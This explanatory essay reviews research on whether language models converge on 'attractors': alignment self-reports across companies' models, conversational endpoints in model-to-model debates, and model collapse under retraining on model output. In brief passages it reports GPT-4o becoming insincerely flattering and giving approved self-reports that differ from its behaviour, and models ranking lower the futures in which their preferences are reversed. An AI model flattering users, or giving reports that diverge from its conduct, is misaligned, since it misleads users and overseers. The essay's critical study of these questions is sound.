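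When the researcher corrected for how pleasant each word sounds, the correlations for the other companies' models fell by 31 to 77 per cent but stayed positive. The correlations for all six Grok models became negative, four of them significantly. The researcher concluded that alignment is a target most companies aim for rather than a natural attractor, which would have drawn in Grok as well.

One critic replied that xAI may have had to train against a pull towards the usual friendly character. If so, the attractor exists but is weak enough for training to overcome. The test measured only finished models, so it can't show whether this happened. The agreement among the other four companies' models is weak evidence for an attractor. All four companies try to produce helpful, honest and harmless assistants, so their models may agree because they share an objective.

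A more basic limitation of self-reports is that companies train their models to give answers people approve of, and a model can give the approved answer about a trait without behaving accordingly. GPT-4o gave answers strongly opposed to becoming more manipulative, but OpenAI has acknowledged that the model became insincerely flattering after an update. The answers can also depend on how researchers ask. In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it may deny valuing one country's people more when asked directly.

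Mazeika and colleagues also used their forced choices to measure how a model ranks futures in which its preference between two outcomes has reversed. Larger models ranked these futures lower when the reversal affected a strong preference. The researchers stress that this doesn't mean current models resist attempts to change them.

In a better test for a friendly attractor, researchers would first train several copies of one base model towards different characters, including an unfriendly one. They would then train all the copies on the same ordinary tasks, without rewarding any particular character, and observe their actions as well as their answers. If the unfriendly copies became friendly and the friendly ones stayed friendly, that would be evidence of an attractor. If every copy kept its character, the differences between companies' models would probably be lasting effects of their training.

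### Three processes that people call attractors

Claims about attractors in language models can refer to at least three different processes.

| Process | What changes | What stays fixed | What might settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights | The objective | The network's properties |
| A long conversation | The text so far | The weights | The style or subject of the replies |
| Repeated retraining on a model's own output | The training text | The base model, if every round restarts from it | The kind of text that the models produce |

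An attractor in one of these processes need not be an attractor in another.

### Where long conversations end up

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, in which a language model argued with either a copy of itself or a different model. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic so that replies on different topics could be compared.

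When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations began in a similar region, but each model then moved toward its own characteristic region. The same happened when the models had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. Repeating some of the conversations with three seeds led to comparable endpoints. Claude Haiku, for example, often commented on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 was unusually combative.

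How separate these regions are is less certain. Ko and Geiping measured it with the score

separation = D / W

where W is the average squared distance of a model's endpoints from their own centre, and D is the average squared distance between these endpoints and those of the nearest other model. They treat any score above 1 as evidence of separation. But D equals the squared distance between the two centres plus the spread of both groups, so the score can never be below 1. Two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score 2.

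The eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, with four below 2, so these scores alone don't show that every model has a separate region. The plotted paths and the repeated conversations are better evidence. A comparison with randomly relabelled endpoints would show how much separation to expect by chance.

Where a conversation between two models ends depends on both of them. Across 17 pairs of different models, the two ended on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each debated its own copy. Some models were easier to move than others. Claude Haiku moved about 27 per cent of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67 per cent. Most models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to their partner's usual endpoint.

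These experiments didn't test whether a model returns to its usual region after a disturbance. Ko and Geiping could test this by starting a debate between two different models, then replacing one with a copy of the other halfway through. If the conversation then moved to the remaining model's usual region, this would be much stronger evidence for a conversational attractor.

As with the "spiritual bliss" conversations, even such a return wouldn't show where training leads, because the weights stay fixed during a conversation. The regions differ between models, which suggests, if anything, that training matters, but the models also differ in architecture, data and size. The missing comparison is between copies of one base model further trained on different objectives, with several seeds for each. If all the copies drifted to the same region in conversation, the region would probably come from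 the base model.

### Retraining models on their own output

When developers repeatedly train language models on text that earlier models wrote, the models' output tends to lose variety, which researchers call model collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, examined where this process leads. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained the original base model on them to produce the next generation's model. They repeated this for ten generations with two base models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using five seeds per condition.

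The text became more regular. In English, the share of regular verb forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87, with changes such as "wrung" becoming "wringed". A score for how systematically the form of sentences reflects their meaning rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The different seeds also became more alike, as the average divergence between their distributions fell from 0.042 to 0.019.

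Guo and colleagues interpret this as convergence to an attractor. They have better evidence than agreement between seeds, because they also started from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The score for systematic structure fell from 0.52 to 0.33 when they started from artificial text, and from 0.41 to 0.31 when they started from natural text.

However, the text becoming less varied may explain part of the fall in divergence. The rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept only 32 per cent of their original diversity. Two random samples of less varied text tend to resemble each other more, even if the models that produced them haven't become more alike. Comparing two samples from the same model at every generation would show how much divergence to expect from sampling alone.

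The process also hadn't finished. At the speed the researchers estimated, 95 per cent of the change would take about 17 generations, and about 83 per cent would have been complete after ten.

The shared base model is a likely reason for the convergence. Guo and colleagues build on a theorem about chains of learners, in which each learner combines what it sees with the same prior expectations and then produces the data for the next. Under certain conditions, the chain ends up reflecting the prior, whatever data it started from. For example, if each generation kept 80 per cent of the difference between its training text and the base model's habits, only 11 per cent would remain after ten generations. The real process is more complicated, since the score for systematic structure rose before it fell, but restarting from the same weights each time would still pull the text towards the same habits.

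The endpoint also depended on how Guo and colleagues selected the text. Keeping the 70 per cent of passages that scored best on tests of clarity and consistency gave a final structure score of 0.48, while keeping a random 70 per cent gave 0.33. Both selections kept the same share of passages, so the difference came from how the passages were chosen. Making the models' word choices less random lowered the final score from 0.31 to 0.24, and making them more random raised it to 0.37.

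The selection of text determines what the next generation learns to imitate, so its effect is evidence against an endpoint that stays the same whatever the models learn to do. However, selection changes only the data, and every generation was trained with the same text-prediction loss. To test the effect of the objective directly, researchers could start two chains from the same base model and text, then train one with ordinary text prediction and the other with an additional reward for rare constructions. They would also need to carry the weights forward from one generation to the next, because restarting from the base model erases changes that could otherwise accumulate.
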